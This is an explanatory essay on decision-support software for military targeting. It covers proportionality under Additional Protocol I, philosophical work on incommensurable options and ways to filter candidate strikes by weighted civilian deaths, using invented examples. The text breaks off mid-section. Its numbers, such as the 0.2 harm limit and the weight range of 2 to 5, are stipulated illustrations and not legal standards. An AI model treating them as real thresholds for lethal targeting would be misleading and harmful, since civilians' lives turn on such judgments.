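# Leaving the final choice among acceptable strikes to a human commander

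## Targeting, civilian harm and options that cannot be ranked

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and when. They now use decision-support systems, which give a human information, options or recommendations but do not carry out the decision. Such a system may sift drone footage, estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, or propose a target. One way to divide the work is to have the software discard every strike that is unlawful or worse than another available strike, and let a human commander choose among the rest. None of the remaining strikes is worse than another, so the commander cannot choose by looking for the best.

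### From target to strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, and each doctrine divides it a little differently (the United States and NATO both count six phases). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several doctrines into four phases. In the first, commanders set the goals. In the second, their staffs identify targets, list them and work out the most suitable means of attacking each one. In the third, a unit carries out the mission, and in the fourth, analysts assess what it achieved. The phases overlap, and staffs often return to an earlier one. The unit uses the weapon only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

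Suppose analysts suspect that a building houses an enemy headquarters. They gather evidence that the enemy uses it and nominate it as a target. Weapons specialists then choose a munition suited to the building and a time and direction of attack, and estimate the harm to people nearby. A legal adviser may review the plan. Finally, an officer with authority over the strike approves it, sends it back for changes or refuses it.

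Militaries can use decision-support systems at almost every point on this path. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that describe (by filtering and flagging information), systems that predict (where enemy troops will move, for instance) and systems that recommend, and a single system may do all three. They think serious use in setting the overall goals is still more aspiration than fact. In the second phase, software can nominate a person whose pattern of behaviour resembles that of known suspects, and one American company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition for a target. In the third phase, software can track a target or show which weapons are available, and in the fourth it can help assess damage. A system that gives a commander a list of acceptable strikes operates between planning and approval, after the staff has generated the options and before anyone has chosen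 one.

### The rules on civilian harm

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). Some states, including the United States, have never ratified it, but customary law contains parallel rules. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that these customary rules apply both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts.

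Article 52(2) allows attacks only on military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge can qualify if the enemy moves supplies over it.

The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) classes such attacks as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on attacks not to launch any that would break this rule. Civilian harm means deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, alone or in combination.

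Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also requires the same people to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Under Article 57(3), when several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that seems likely to put civilian lives and objects in the least danger. Even after someone has approved a strike, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be a military one or the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive.

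The proportionality rule assesses each strike separately, weighing its civilian harm against its military advantage. The duty to minimise civilian harm applies mainly to different ways of attacking one objective, and Article 57(3) to objectives of similar military value. None of these rules settles the choice between two lawful strikes when one promises more military advantage and the other spares more civilians.

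### Neither better nor equal

Choices like this are common outside war. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes someone choosing between tart, cool lemon sorbet and sweet, warm apple pie, based only on which tastes better to them at that moment. After trying both, the person may judge that neither tastes better.

A person who finds neither the pie nor the sorbet tastier may still not find them equally good, and Chang gives a way to check, called the small improvement test. The person adds enough whipped cream to the pie to make it definitely tastier than before. If the pie and sorbet had been equally good, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet, because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. But the person may taste both again and still find neither better, in which case the original pie and the sorbet were not equally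 good. In general, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good.

Philosophers call such pairs incommensurable, but not all in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to options when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is the sense used here. Chang uses it for something weaker, the lack of a common unit of measurement, and points out that this need not prevent a ranking. No unit measures both a slice of pie and the achievement of a lifetime, but the achievement clearly adds more to a life. Military advantage and civilian life also have no agreed common unit, yet flattening an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked truck is plainly worse than leaving the truck alone. The proportionality rule depends on people being able to make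 such comparisons.

Suppose a commander can carry out only one strike tonight, against either a headquarters or a bridge. Destroying the headquarters would bring a high military advantage, and the staff expects about five civilian deaths. Destroying the bridge would bring a lower advantage, with about one expected civilian death. Suppose also that both strikes pass the proportionality rule and that the planners have already found the least harmful feasible way to carry out each. Article 57(3) does not decide between them because the advantages are not similar. The headquarters strike is better for the campaign and the bridge strike is better for the civilians, but neither seems better overall.

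A small improvement to one strike can help test whether the two are equal. Suppose the planners discover that by waiting two hours they could attack the headquarters with the same effect and four expected deaths instead of five. The later attack is better than the earlier one, and if it is feasible, the duty to minimise civilian harm requires the commander to prefer it. But someone who was torn between the headquarters and the bridge at five deaths may well still be torn at four. For that person the original strikes cannot have been equal, since if they had been, saving a life would have decided the choice. If the saved life does decide it, the original strikes may have been equal. The example stipulates its numbers, but real estimates of civilian deaths are rough, and a difference of one could easily fall within the margin of error.

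### Missing facts and missing rankings

That roughness suggests a simpler explanation for the commander's difficulty, a lack of information. The commander may not know whether the enemy general is in the building tonight or whether a family sleeps in the house next door. Often this will be most of the problem, and more surveillance is then the remedy. Incommensurability concerns the difficulty that remains once the relevant facts are known.

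Chang's dessert case aims to show that two options can remain unranked even when the chooser knows everything relevant. The person eating the pie is the best judge of how it tastes to them, so no missing fact explains why neither dessert is better. Chang argues that the same is true for a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. For choices where people lack this authority over the answer, Chang relies on practical certainty, which means enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. A person can be sure enough that they switched off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but they would need far more confidence that they hadn't left a baby in a hot car.

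The argument about desserts does not extend easily to air strikes. A commander has no special authority over how a headquarters weighs against the lives of strangers, and on Chang's account high stakes make practical certainty harder to reach. The argument does establish that a choice can be hard even when no information is missing. But philosophers who agree about the dessert could reasonably disagree about whether the choice between the headquarters and the bridge is hard for that reason.

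Philosophers also disagree about what is going on when neither option seems better. In an earlier article, *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang sorts the views into four. Some philosophers hold that one option must be better or the two must be equal, but people cannot tell which. Others hold that the options cannot be compared at all. A third group attributes the difficulty to vagueness in the word "better". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after their hairs are counted, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that the headquarters strike is better than the bridge strike. John Broome is the best-known defender of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples have weakened Broome's main argument, but the view has the advantage of simplicity, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

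Chang herself proposes that such options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Parity would be a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. When one dessert is tastier than another, the difference has a size and favours one side. When they are equally tasty, the difference is zero. *Hard Choices* explains that when they are on a par, the difference in tastiness is not zero but favours neither.

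Chang argues through a chain of small steps that options on a par are comparable. Chang's own example is Mozart and Michelangelo, but the argument works for strikes too. An attack on the headquarters that would kill a great many civilians is clearly worse than the attack on the bridge, so the two are comparable. Expected deaths are then taken away one at a time until five remain. If one small change in a single respect can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the two strikes are still comparable at the end. This reasoning is much like the old puzzle in which taking away one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang acknowledges the likeness and argues that it is harmless, but several critics reject the chain.

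For anyone building a targeting system, the important difference is between the first view and the other three. If the problem is that the commander does not know which strike is best, there is a best strike (or a tie for best), and better data or analysis might one day find it. On the other three views, more data will not produce a ranking, because there is no definite ranking to find. Unless someone finds a ranking, software has no good reason on any of the four views to discard either the headquarters strike or the bridge strike as the worse of the two.

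### A filter, a list and a human choice

The list design builds on that consequence. In the first step, software filters the available strikes. It removes those that the law of war forbids, which leaves the lawful set, and then removes every strike that is worse than another available one, which leaves the admissible set. In the second step, the system shows the admissible set to the commander as a list, and in the third, the commander chooses. With three more candidates added to the headquarters and the bridge, the filter might work as follows.

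| Candidate strike | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters at midday, street market open | High | About 60 | Removed as unlawful: excessive harm |
| Headquarters at night, large bomb | High | About 9 | Removed as unlawful: a smaller bomb would do the same work |
| Headquarters at night, small bomb | High | About 5 | Listed |
| Bridge | Lower | About 1 | Listed |
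| Fuel depot | Lower still | About 1 | Removed: lawful, but worse than the bridge |

The fuel depot shows why the two sets differ. Attacking it would be lawful, because the law does not oblige a commander to seek the greatest possible advantage, but it would be a poorer use of the night than attacking the bridge. The table also depends on someone having judged sixty deaths to be excessive and five not to be. How software could apply such judgments is a separate problem.

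A more familiar kind of decision-support system recommends a single strike. It could run the same filter, but it would need a further rule to choose between the two strikes, and the commander would see only the chosen one, to approve or refuse. If the headquarters and the bridge really are on a par, the merits of the two strikes don't support any such rule, and a commander who sees only "headquarters, five expected deaths" may never learn that another strike was no worse.

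Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People still make decisions about it, such as which types of target it may attack, but they do so in advance and in general terms. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it. Whether a system selects targets for a human or attacks them itself can depend on a setting. The American Patriot missile system leaves the engagement of a selected target to its operator in manual mode but engages the target by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

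In principle, the list design leaves the human the most to do. How much the commander decides in practice depends partly on who exercises discretion. The law gives commanders some room to differ over what counts as excessive, and if engineers or a distant staff settle that question in the filter, their judgments have already shaped the list the commander receives. It also depends on what is left to judge when the remaining strikes are equally defensible. A commander with no reason to prefer the bridge to the headquarters might as well toss a coin, unless choosing between such options can involve something more. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checking and judgment, can turn the user of a decision-support system into a passive approver of its recommendations. A list of two strikes at least forces a choice, but a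 tired officer with ninety seconds to decide can simply take the first one.

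## How a system could decide which strikes to list

Software needs something more exact than "high" and "lower" to compare strikes. The simplest approach gives each strike two numbers, one for its military advantage and one for the civilian deaths the staff expects. The six strikes below extend the earlier example. Their numbers are invented, and a point of military advantage has no meaning outside the example. A real assessment would also have to count injuries and damage to civilian objects.

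| Strike | Military advantage | Expected deaths | Deaths per point of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: headquarters | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| B: bridge | 25 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C: radar station | 33 | 4 | 0.12 |
| D: ammunition store | 32 | 3 | 0.09 |
| E: fuel depot | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| F: vehicle workshop | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

### Filtering six strikes down to three

The filter first applies the proportionality rule. Suppose the designers treat a strike's civilian harm as excessive when it exceeds 0.2 expected deaths per point of advantage. The workshop (F) comes out at 0.4, so the software removes it. The other five pass and form the lawful set, though a test this crude may misjudge some strikes.

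The next comparison does not require deciding how many points a life is worth. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option matches or beats it on every measure while beating it on at least one. The fuel depot (E) fails this test because striking the bridge would cause the same one expected death and bring 25 points instead of 10. The other four strikes pass because, going from B to D to C to A, each brings more advantage than the one before it but also more expected deaths.

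Pareto comparison therefore keeps C, even though C would cost one more expected death than D for a single extra point of advantage. To discard C, the software needs a weight, meaning how much military advantage one expected civilian death cancels in a scoring formula:

score = advantage − (weight × expected deaths)

At a weight of 3, for instance, the headquarters scores 40 − 15 = 25.

| Strike | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
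|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: headquarters | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| B: bridge | 23 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| C: radar station | 25 | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| D: ammunition store | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 |

With a single weight, the software can nearly always identify one best strike. That strike is the headquarters if the weight is 3 and the bridge if it is 4. The ranking switches at 3.75, where both score 21.25. An engineer who entered 3 instead of 4 would have made the choice between them for every commander who later used the system.

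The alternative is to give the software a range of reasonable weights, say 2 to 5, and have it discard a strike only if some other single strike outscores it at every weight in that range. The software discards C because the headquarters outscores it throughout, by five points at a weight of 2 and by two points at a weight of 5. D also outscores C throughout. The software keeps the headquarters, which leads at the low weights, and the bridge, which leads at the high ones. It also keeps D, because the headquarters beats D only at weights below 4 and the bridge beats D only at weights above 3.5. The admissible set is therefore A, B and D.

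The system needs to compare two strikes only at weights of 2 and 5. Each score falls at a constant rate as the weight rises, so a strike that outscores another at both weights also outscores it at every weight in between. Pareto comparison is the same method with every positive weight allowed, which would put C back on the list.

A range of weights also reproduces the result of the small improvement test. Suppose new intelligence raises the advantage of the headquarters strike from 40 to 41. The improved strike scores higher than the old one at every weight, but at a weight of 5 it scores 16 against the bridge's 20, so it still does not beat the bridge across the whole range. With a single weight of 3.75, the original two strikes would have scored the same, and the extra point would have put the headquarters strike ahead.

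Saving a life is a larger improvement in this formula, worth two to five points. If the planners could cut the expected deaths at the headquarters from five to four, that strike would outscore the bridge at every weight below 5 and tie with it at 5. The bridge would stay on the list only because of that tie. On this model, whether a commander who was torn at five deaths could still reasonably be torn at four depends on exactly where the range of weights ends.

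### Why one score is not enough

Most software that pursues several objectives either combines them into one score or lists the Pareto-optimal options. In the philosophy paper *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that neither method can identify incommensurable options, which are neither equal nor better or worse than each other. A single score always makes one option better or makes the two equal. A Pareto list keeps both options, but it doesn't show how they compare. In Wang's example, a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges would both be listed whether the shopper valued them equally, clearly preferred one, or could not rank them. In a more extreme example, a Pareto algorithm would treat the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake as an open trade-off.

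Many systems give a probability to each option, but an even split is not enough to identify a hard choice. Wang argues that it can equally come from missing information or from two options being equally good. For example, a system may split evenly between the headquarters and the bridge only because it lacks a recent photograph of the bridge.

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a set of scoring models that differ slightly in the weights they give each objective. If every model scores the same option highest, the system treats that option as better. If every model scores the options equally, the system treats them as equal. If different models score different options highest, the system reports a hard choice. Running the strike formula at weights of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would make a small ensemble. Wang does not build or test an ensemble, but expects it to be slower and more expensive than a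 single model. For a handful of strikes with two numbers each, the extra computing would be trivial.

The philosophical basis comes from *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021). Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that people who compare options by several criteria can usually weigh those criteria in a range of admissible ways, each of which produces a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them, and incommensurable if the permissible rankings disagree. A preference is permissible unless it is unfitting, meaning that people ought not to have it. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that an unfitting preference may still be legal, so the range of weights the law allows may differ from the range their theory requires.

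They also argue that incommensurability comes in degrees. It may be impossible to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, but the comparison favours Einstein slightly over Chopin, more over Schumann, and plainly over Salieri. One option is "almost better" than another if it is higher in nearly all permissible rankings. Software could similarly report the share of the range over which one strike outscores another. The headquarters outscores the bridge over about 58 per cent of the range from 2 to 5, and D over about 67 per cent.

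Such percentages depend on the counting method. Leaving ties aside, the range from 2 to 5 produces five different rankings of A, B, C and D, and the headquarters is above D in four of them. Counting rankings therefore gives 80 per cent, whereas measuring the range gave 67, and nothing in the example favours either method. The filter also should not discard a strike just because it is almost worse than another. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that "almost better" can run in a circle, with each option almost better than the next and the last almost better than the first, so a filter that removed almost-worse options would remove every option in the circle.

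Robust optimisation, an engineering technique that resembles the ensemble, looks for decisions that hold up across a range of uncertain values. According to Wang, it assumes that one correct weight exists but nobody knows it for sure, while the ensemble assumes that no single weight is correct even when all the facts are known. The arithmetic for the six strikes could be identical under both assumptions. But further study might justify narrowing the range only if there is a correct weight; otherwise, narrowing it is a further value judgment.

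The ensemble also weakens the broad form of Wang's claim, that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. Each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, and together they separate hard choices from easy ones once someone supplies the range. However, they cannot determine whether the range is right. A range that is too wide makes easy choices look hard, and one that is too narrow does the reverse.

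### The strike that is never the best

D passes the filter although it never has the highest score. The headquarters scores highest up to a weight of 3.75, and the bridge scores highest above that. A stricter rule would keep only the options that score highest at some weight in the range, which would remove D and leave A and B.

Decision theorists have disagreed about these rules for decades, mostly in cases where the probabilities, rather than the weights, are unsettled. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, calls the permissive rule maximality and names the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley among its supporters. He defends the strict rule, called E-admissibility. In his example, two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on a policy in the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once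 last, and Tony ranks them in reverse. Suppose each leader scores his best option 1, his worst 0 and phased withdrawal below 0.5. Any average of their scores then puts phased withdrawal below 0.5 and at least one other policy at 0.5 or above, so Levi concludes that they must not choose phased withdrawal. Maximality permits it, because neither of the other policies ranks above it for both leaders.

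The ammunition store (D) is in the same position as phased withdrawal. Among A, B and D, it lies three-sevenths of the way from worst to best at a weight of 2, and two-fifths of the way at a weight of 5. A commander who chose it could not defend the choice by naming a weight, because another strike scores higher at any weight in the range, and this is a serious argument for the strict rule. But no single alternative scores higher than D at every weight in the range. The commander may have no exact weight in mind and simply want more advantage than the bridge offers, with fewer deaths than the headquarters strike would cause.

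The scores are also too rough to support the stricter rule here. D has 32 points of advantage and would need 32.5 to tie the leading strikes at a weight of 3.75. With 33 points it would be the best strike at weights between 3.5 and 4. An ensemble with models only at 2, 3 and 5 would not show this, so a builder who wanted the strict rule would have to check the whole range. Discarding D over half a point of stipulated advantage seems rash. The admissible set leaves out only strikes that are worse than some other available strike, so it includes D.

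Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast both rules with a more cautious one, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Every strike here scores lowest at a weight of 5, the top of the range, so the cautious rule would compare the strikes only at that weight and list only the bridge, which leads there.

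### Targeting law written as formulas

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, wrote out parts of the law of targeting as formulas. They describe a hypothetical system that takes over all of a commander's functions, though they add that a decision aid might use only some of its modules. Their three main rules compare incidental harm (IH) with military advantage (MA):

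1. Similar advantage, from Article 57(3): if x and y have similar MA and x has lower IH, select x; else select y.
2. Proportionality: x is legal if IH divided by MA is no greater than a limit p, and illegal otherwise.
3. Minimisation: select the option whose IH divided by MA is lower than that of every other option.

The second rule is the limit that removed the workshop, with p set at 0.2. The first rule works well when two strikes have similar advantages. If 33 and 32 count as similar, it selects D over C whichever of them is called x, as Article 57(3) would require. The "else" in the formula causes a problem when the advantages differ. The headquarters and the bridge have advantages of 40 and 25, so the condition fails and the formula selects y, which could be either target depending on which one is called x. Article 57(3) itself applies only when advantages are similar.

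Another difficulty is that the formula doesn't specify how many points apart two strikes can be and still count as similar. Suppose the limit were eight. D (32) would eliminate the headquarters (40), and the bridge (25) would eliminate D. Only the bridge would remain, even though it is fifteen points below the headquarters, which is too far to count as similar.

The minimisation rule removes nearly every option. In the example, it returns only the bridge, which has the lowest ratio, at 0.04. Kwik and colleagues have the system run its tests separately, keep the options that pass them all and rank those by military advantage. Since the third test lets at most one option through, there would be nothing to rank.

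Choosing the strike with the lowest ratio can also produce odd results. A strike worth one point that would kill nobody has a ratio of zero, so it would rank above both the bridge and the headquarters. The formula also compares strikes on different targets, which the legal duty to minimise harm mostly does not require. Kwik and colleagues explain that commanders may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much advantage, but the formula leaves out this exception. It would be closer to the law if the software compared only ways of attacking a single target and someone specified how much lost advantage is too much.

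*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) revises the model and removes the "else" branch. A strike now passes the Article 57(3) test unless another strike offers equal advantage with less harm to civilians. The text uses the word "comparable" for the advantage, but the formula uses an equals sign, so C at 33 and D at 32 would both pass. The new proportionality formula also appears to contain an error. As printed, it can reject a strike because the strike's military advantage has risen, which is the reverse of the legal rule.

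The minimisation test remains, and a strike must still pass every test, so again only the bridge can make the list. The model also removes strikes that fall short of the commander's goals, which may exclude the bridge too. If the commander wants at least 30 points of advantage, the bridge fails the goal test and the other strikes have already failed the minimisation test, so the list is empty. Zurek and colleagues take an empty list to mean that no attack could meet the commander's goals within the law. In the example that would be false, because the headquarters strike is worth 40 points and is within the harm limit.

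Despite these faults, the formulas have an advantage over a trained model that only outputs a target: both versions separate the estimates, which may come from machine learning, from the legal tests, which follow written rules. Anyone who can read the rules can find the "else" branch and argue about it. The list design could keep that structure and replace the minimum ratio with a comparison over a range of weights. Whether the law allows software to do such filtering is a separate issue, because the law leaves commanders a margin of judgment.

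### Who supplies the numbers

The list so far has depended largely on the range being 2 to 5. If the range were 2 to 3.5, the headquarters would outscore every other strike throughout and be the only one listed. If it were 4 to 5, only the bridge would be listed. Whoever sets the range can therefore decide between the headquarters and the bridge without ever comparing them, perhaps years before the strike.

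A government could set the range as policy, or a senior commander could set it for one campaign. The range could also come from a survey of experienced officers. However, the filter leaves a strike off the list only if every weight in the range rules it out, so one officer's answer could change the list. If nine officers put the weight between 4 and 5 and a tenth put it at 3, the tenth officer's answer would be enough to put the headquarters back on. Someone would have to decide whether that answer was a reasonable view or a mistake, so a survey might be less neutral than it seems. Even if the officers agreed, they might not settle on a single weight. Wang points out that experts could agree completely on which values matter and also agree that no precise weighting of them is correct.

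Software could instead learn the weights from past decisions, but Wang raises a problem that applies to any system trained on people's choices. Someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, been unable to rank the two and picked one arbitrarily, or come to prefer Lisbon only after further thought. The record is the same in all three cases. Likewise, one cannot infer from a log that a commander who attacked a headquarters and left a bridge alone thought the bridge strike was worse. Asking people to label options as incommensurable would help only if they could reliably tell incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, and Wang doubts that this could be done with large numbers of people.

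Kwik and colleagues suggest producing the scores by having human annotators rate the possible results of attacks, then training a statistical model to predict ratings for new cases. The system would multiply the rating of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. A commander might distinguish between a strike that would almost certainly kill five people and one with an even chance of killing ten or nobody, depending perhaps on whether a family is at home. The formula treats them alike because both have five expected deaths.

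Zurek and colleagues call the rating of advantage and harm the most controversial element of their approach. They write that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but that it is less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They leave open whether a commander or an automatic system should do the rating, and observe that even an automatic system would depend on formulas or training labels that people supplied.

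Military advantage is also hard to score because, in the model, it combines narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity, which must themselves be weighted. The headquarters might be worth 40 points to an officer who cares most about disruption and 30 to one who cares most about ground. Some of the incommensurability is then inside the advantage score, and varying the weight on civilian deaths will not reveal it. A more faithful filter would also vary the weights within that score, and would probably list more strikes.

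Some builders use rules instead of points. *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) describes each attack by four features. Injury, death and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. That makes 54 combinations, and rules drawn from experts label each one proportionate or disproportionate. The rules label 20 combinations disproportionate if harm to civilians means only physical harm, and 24 if it also includes psychological harm. The builder's choice of definition therefore changes four kinds of attack from lawful to unlawful. The categories are also too coarse to distinguish between two strikes that both fall under "medium".

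A more basic objection is that the numbers misrepresent the legal judgment. Kwik and colleagues accept that human commanders do not weigh advantage and harm as quantities. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality has grown from a space for discretion within particular rules into a general search for compromise, and that AI decision support suits it because both build on cost-benefit analysis. If so, the fact that the rule is easy to turn into a ratio is not evidence that a ratio captures it. A partial defence is that the filter needs much less than full scores. It can remove the fuel depot if the bridge is judged to matter more and attacking the bridge would kill no more people. Removing C requires a rough estimate of the weight, and only choosing between the headquarters and the bridge would require a precise one.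 A filter that removes more options therefore relies more on numbers that are hard to defend.

### Whether to list "do not strike"

A commander can always decline to attack, but the filter would remove that option if the software treated it like the others. Not striking brings no advantage and causes no deaths, so it scores zero at every weight. In the example, the harm limit of 0.2 is the same as requiring a score of at least zero at a weight of 5. Since 5 is also the highest weight in the range, a strike that passes the limit can't score below zero at any weight in the range. The headquarters scores at least 15 throughout, so the software would rank attacking it above doing nothing. It would also rank attacking the bridge above doing nothing.

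Widening the range would barely help, because the bridge keeps a positive score until the weight reaches 25. The formula omits the usual reasons for holding fire, such as saving munitions, waiting for better intelligence or not revealing how the unit found the target. The designers could try to score these reasons, or they could put "do not strike" on every list by rule. In the model of Zurek and colleagues, refraining is the outcome only when no strike passes the tests, so it never appears as an alternative to a strike that passes. A commander who sees only A, B and D might consider which of them to attack without first considering whether to attack at all.

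### When an estimate is wrong

The system can guarantee that no strike on the list is worse than another only if its estimates are right. Suppose an apartment behind the headquarters is occupied, so the strike should be expected to kill nine people instead of five. It would then cause 0.225 deaths per point of advantage, which is over the limit of 0.2. It would also score lower than the bridge at every weight in the range, with 22 against the bridge's 23 even at a weight of 2, which favours it most. The system would still list it, with five expected deaths, as one of three strikes the commander is free to choose from.

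This is an error of inclusion, meaning that the list contains a strike the filter should have removed. The same wrong number can also cause an error of exclusion, where the list omits a strike the filter should have kept. With the true figure, the headquarters (A) drops out and the ammunition store (D) becomes the best strike at weights from 2 to 3.5. A system using the stricter rule, which keeps only strikes that are best at some weight, should therefore have listed B and D, but it listed A and B. A system with a single weight of 3 recommended the headquarters when it should have recommended the ammunition store.

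Software can also misapply the legal test when its inputs are correct. Maathuis (2026), in *Artificial Immune System for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained an algorithm modelled on the immune system to detect disproportionate attacks among the same 54 combinations. The weakest of the four final versions caught 58 per cent of the disproportionate cases and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the proportionate ones. The best caught 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent, so as a filter it would still let through one disproportionate attack in ten. These rates measure agreement with the experts' table, which already contained an answer for every combination, so looking up the answers would have produced no errors. The experiment does not show how often such software would be wrong about real attacks, where no table supplies the answer.

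A commander has a better chance of noticing a strike that was wrongly listed than one that was wrongly removed. If the headquarters is on the list by mistake, the commander or a legal adviser can still ask about the apartment before approving the strike. If the staff had estimated nine deaths when the correct number was five, the software would have removed a lawful strike, and nobody looking at the list would know it had existed. The system could guard against this by keeping the removed strikes available, each with the reason for its removal.

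The system could also show how much an estimate can change before the list changes. The strike on the headquarters stays within the harm limit up to eight expected deaths, three more than the staff's estimate of five. The commander could then ask whether the staff might have missed more than three people, which is easier to answer than whether five is exactly right.

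## The discretion the law gives commanders

The filter in the six-strike example removed the vehicle workshop for exceeding a limit of 0.2 expected deaths per point of military advantage. No treaty contains such a limit. Additional Protocol I refers only to "excessive" harm, which people have to judge in each case. When several strikes are lawful, the law also often leaves commanders free to choose among them. The list design moves much of the judgment about excessive harm into software and leaves the commander to choose among the strikes that pass.

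### Judging harm and choosing a strike

A commander who misjudges whether harm is excessive may order an unlawful attack, whereas a poor choice among lawful strikes may waste a bomb or miss an opportunity but is still lawful.

The two kinds of discretion are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same order. For example, two commanders might both decide to attack the bridge instead of the headquarters. The first thinks striking the headquarters would be unlawful because five civilian deaths would be excessive for that target. The second thinks the strike would be lawful but would rather spare the civilians. If the software had left the headquarters off the list, only the second commander would have lost an option.

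Commanders have discretion to choose among lawful strikes mainly because the law doesn't regulate that choice, except between objectives that offer similar advantages. But the Protocol's rules on attacks don't entitle a commander to choose against a superior's orders. A general may put a fuel depot off limits even though the law permits attacking it.

Discretion to judge harm has a more explicit basis in Article 57(2)(a), which places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria said that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that state practice now mostly rejects that restriction. The British military manual, for instance, assigns responsibility to anyone with any discretion in how to carry out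 the attack, from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

That test is hard to apply to the list design. A staff officer who sets the range of weights for tonight's operation has discretion of this kind. An engineer who set the range years earlier arguably did not plan or decide upon any attack, although the engineer's numbers may determine whether the headquarters appears on the list. The commander would then owe the legal duty, but the engineer, who may not owe it, would already have made much of the judgment.

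In the ICRC's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues write that the rule leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement", which they should use with common sense and good faith. But good faith alone does not make an attack lawful. Lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander could have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The margin of judgment is the range within which two reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case without either of them breaking the law.

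Judgment is still needed after a commander approves a strike, because Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere. A strike that was lawful when the list was drawn up may therefore become unlawful within hours.

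### The argument that a list preserves discretion

A defender of the list design could argue as follows:

1. The law permits a commander to choose from a range of strikes.
2. The list contains that range.
3. Choosing a strike from within the range is all that the law requires of the commander.

If all this is true, a commander who chooses from the list meets every legal requirement and keeps all the discretion the law gives.

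The law permits a range of choices, even if the limits of that range are unclear. The other two claims are harder to defend.

### Lawful strikes missing from the list

Five of the six strikes in the example are lawful, at least if the radar station and the ammunition store do not offer similar advantages, but the list contains only three. Besides the unlawful strike, the software removed the strikes on the fuel depot and the radar station because other strikes outclassed them.

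The defender can make a narrower claim, that the list contains every lawful strike except those that are worse than another. Few commanders would object to losing the option of a strike that kills as many civilians as another for less military advantage. If the scores include everything that matters, the list omits no strike that a commander would have good reason to choose.

But the two measures in the table will often leave something out. The ICRC's online casebook lists factors that affect which precautions are feasible, including the need to keep certain weapons for later attacks on targets that are more important or more dangerous for civilians. The same need can affect the choice of target. Suppose destroying the bridge would use up the unit's last precision bomb, while ordinary shells could destroy the fuel depot at the same risk to civilians. A commander who expects to need the bomb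 tomorrow, against a rocket launcher beside a hospital, has a good reason to attack the depot tonight. The depot strike is worse on both measures but may still be the better decision. If the system keeps the strikes it removed available, the commander can at least notice the problem.

The harm limit creates a more serious mismatch. The designers set it at 0.2, but if the law leaves a margin of judgment, reasonable commanders could set different limits. The table shows what would happen to the six strikes under three limits, with the range of weights still 2 to 5.

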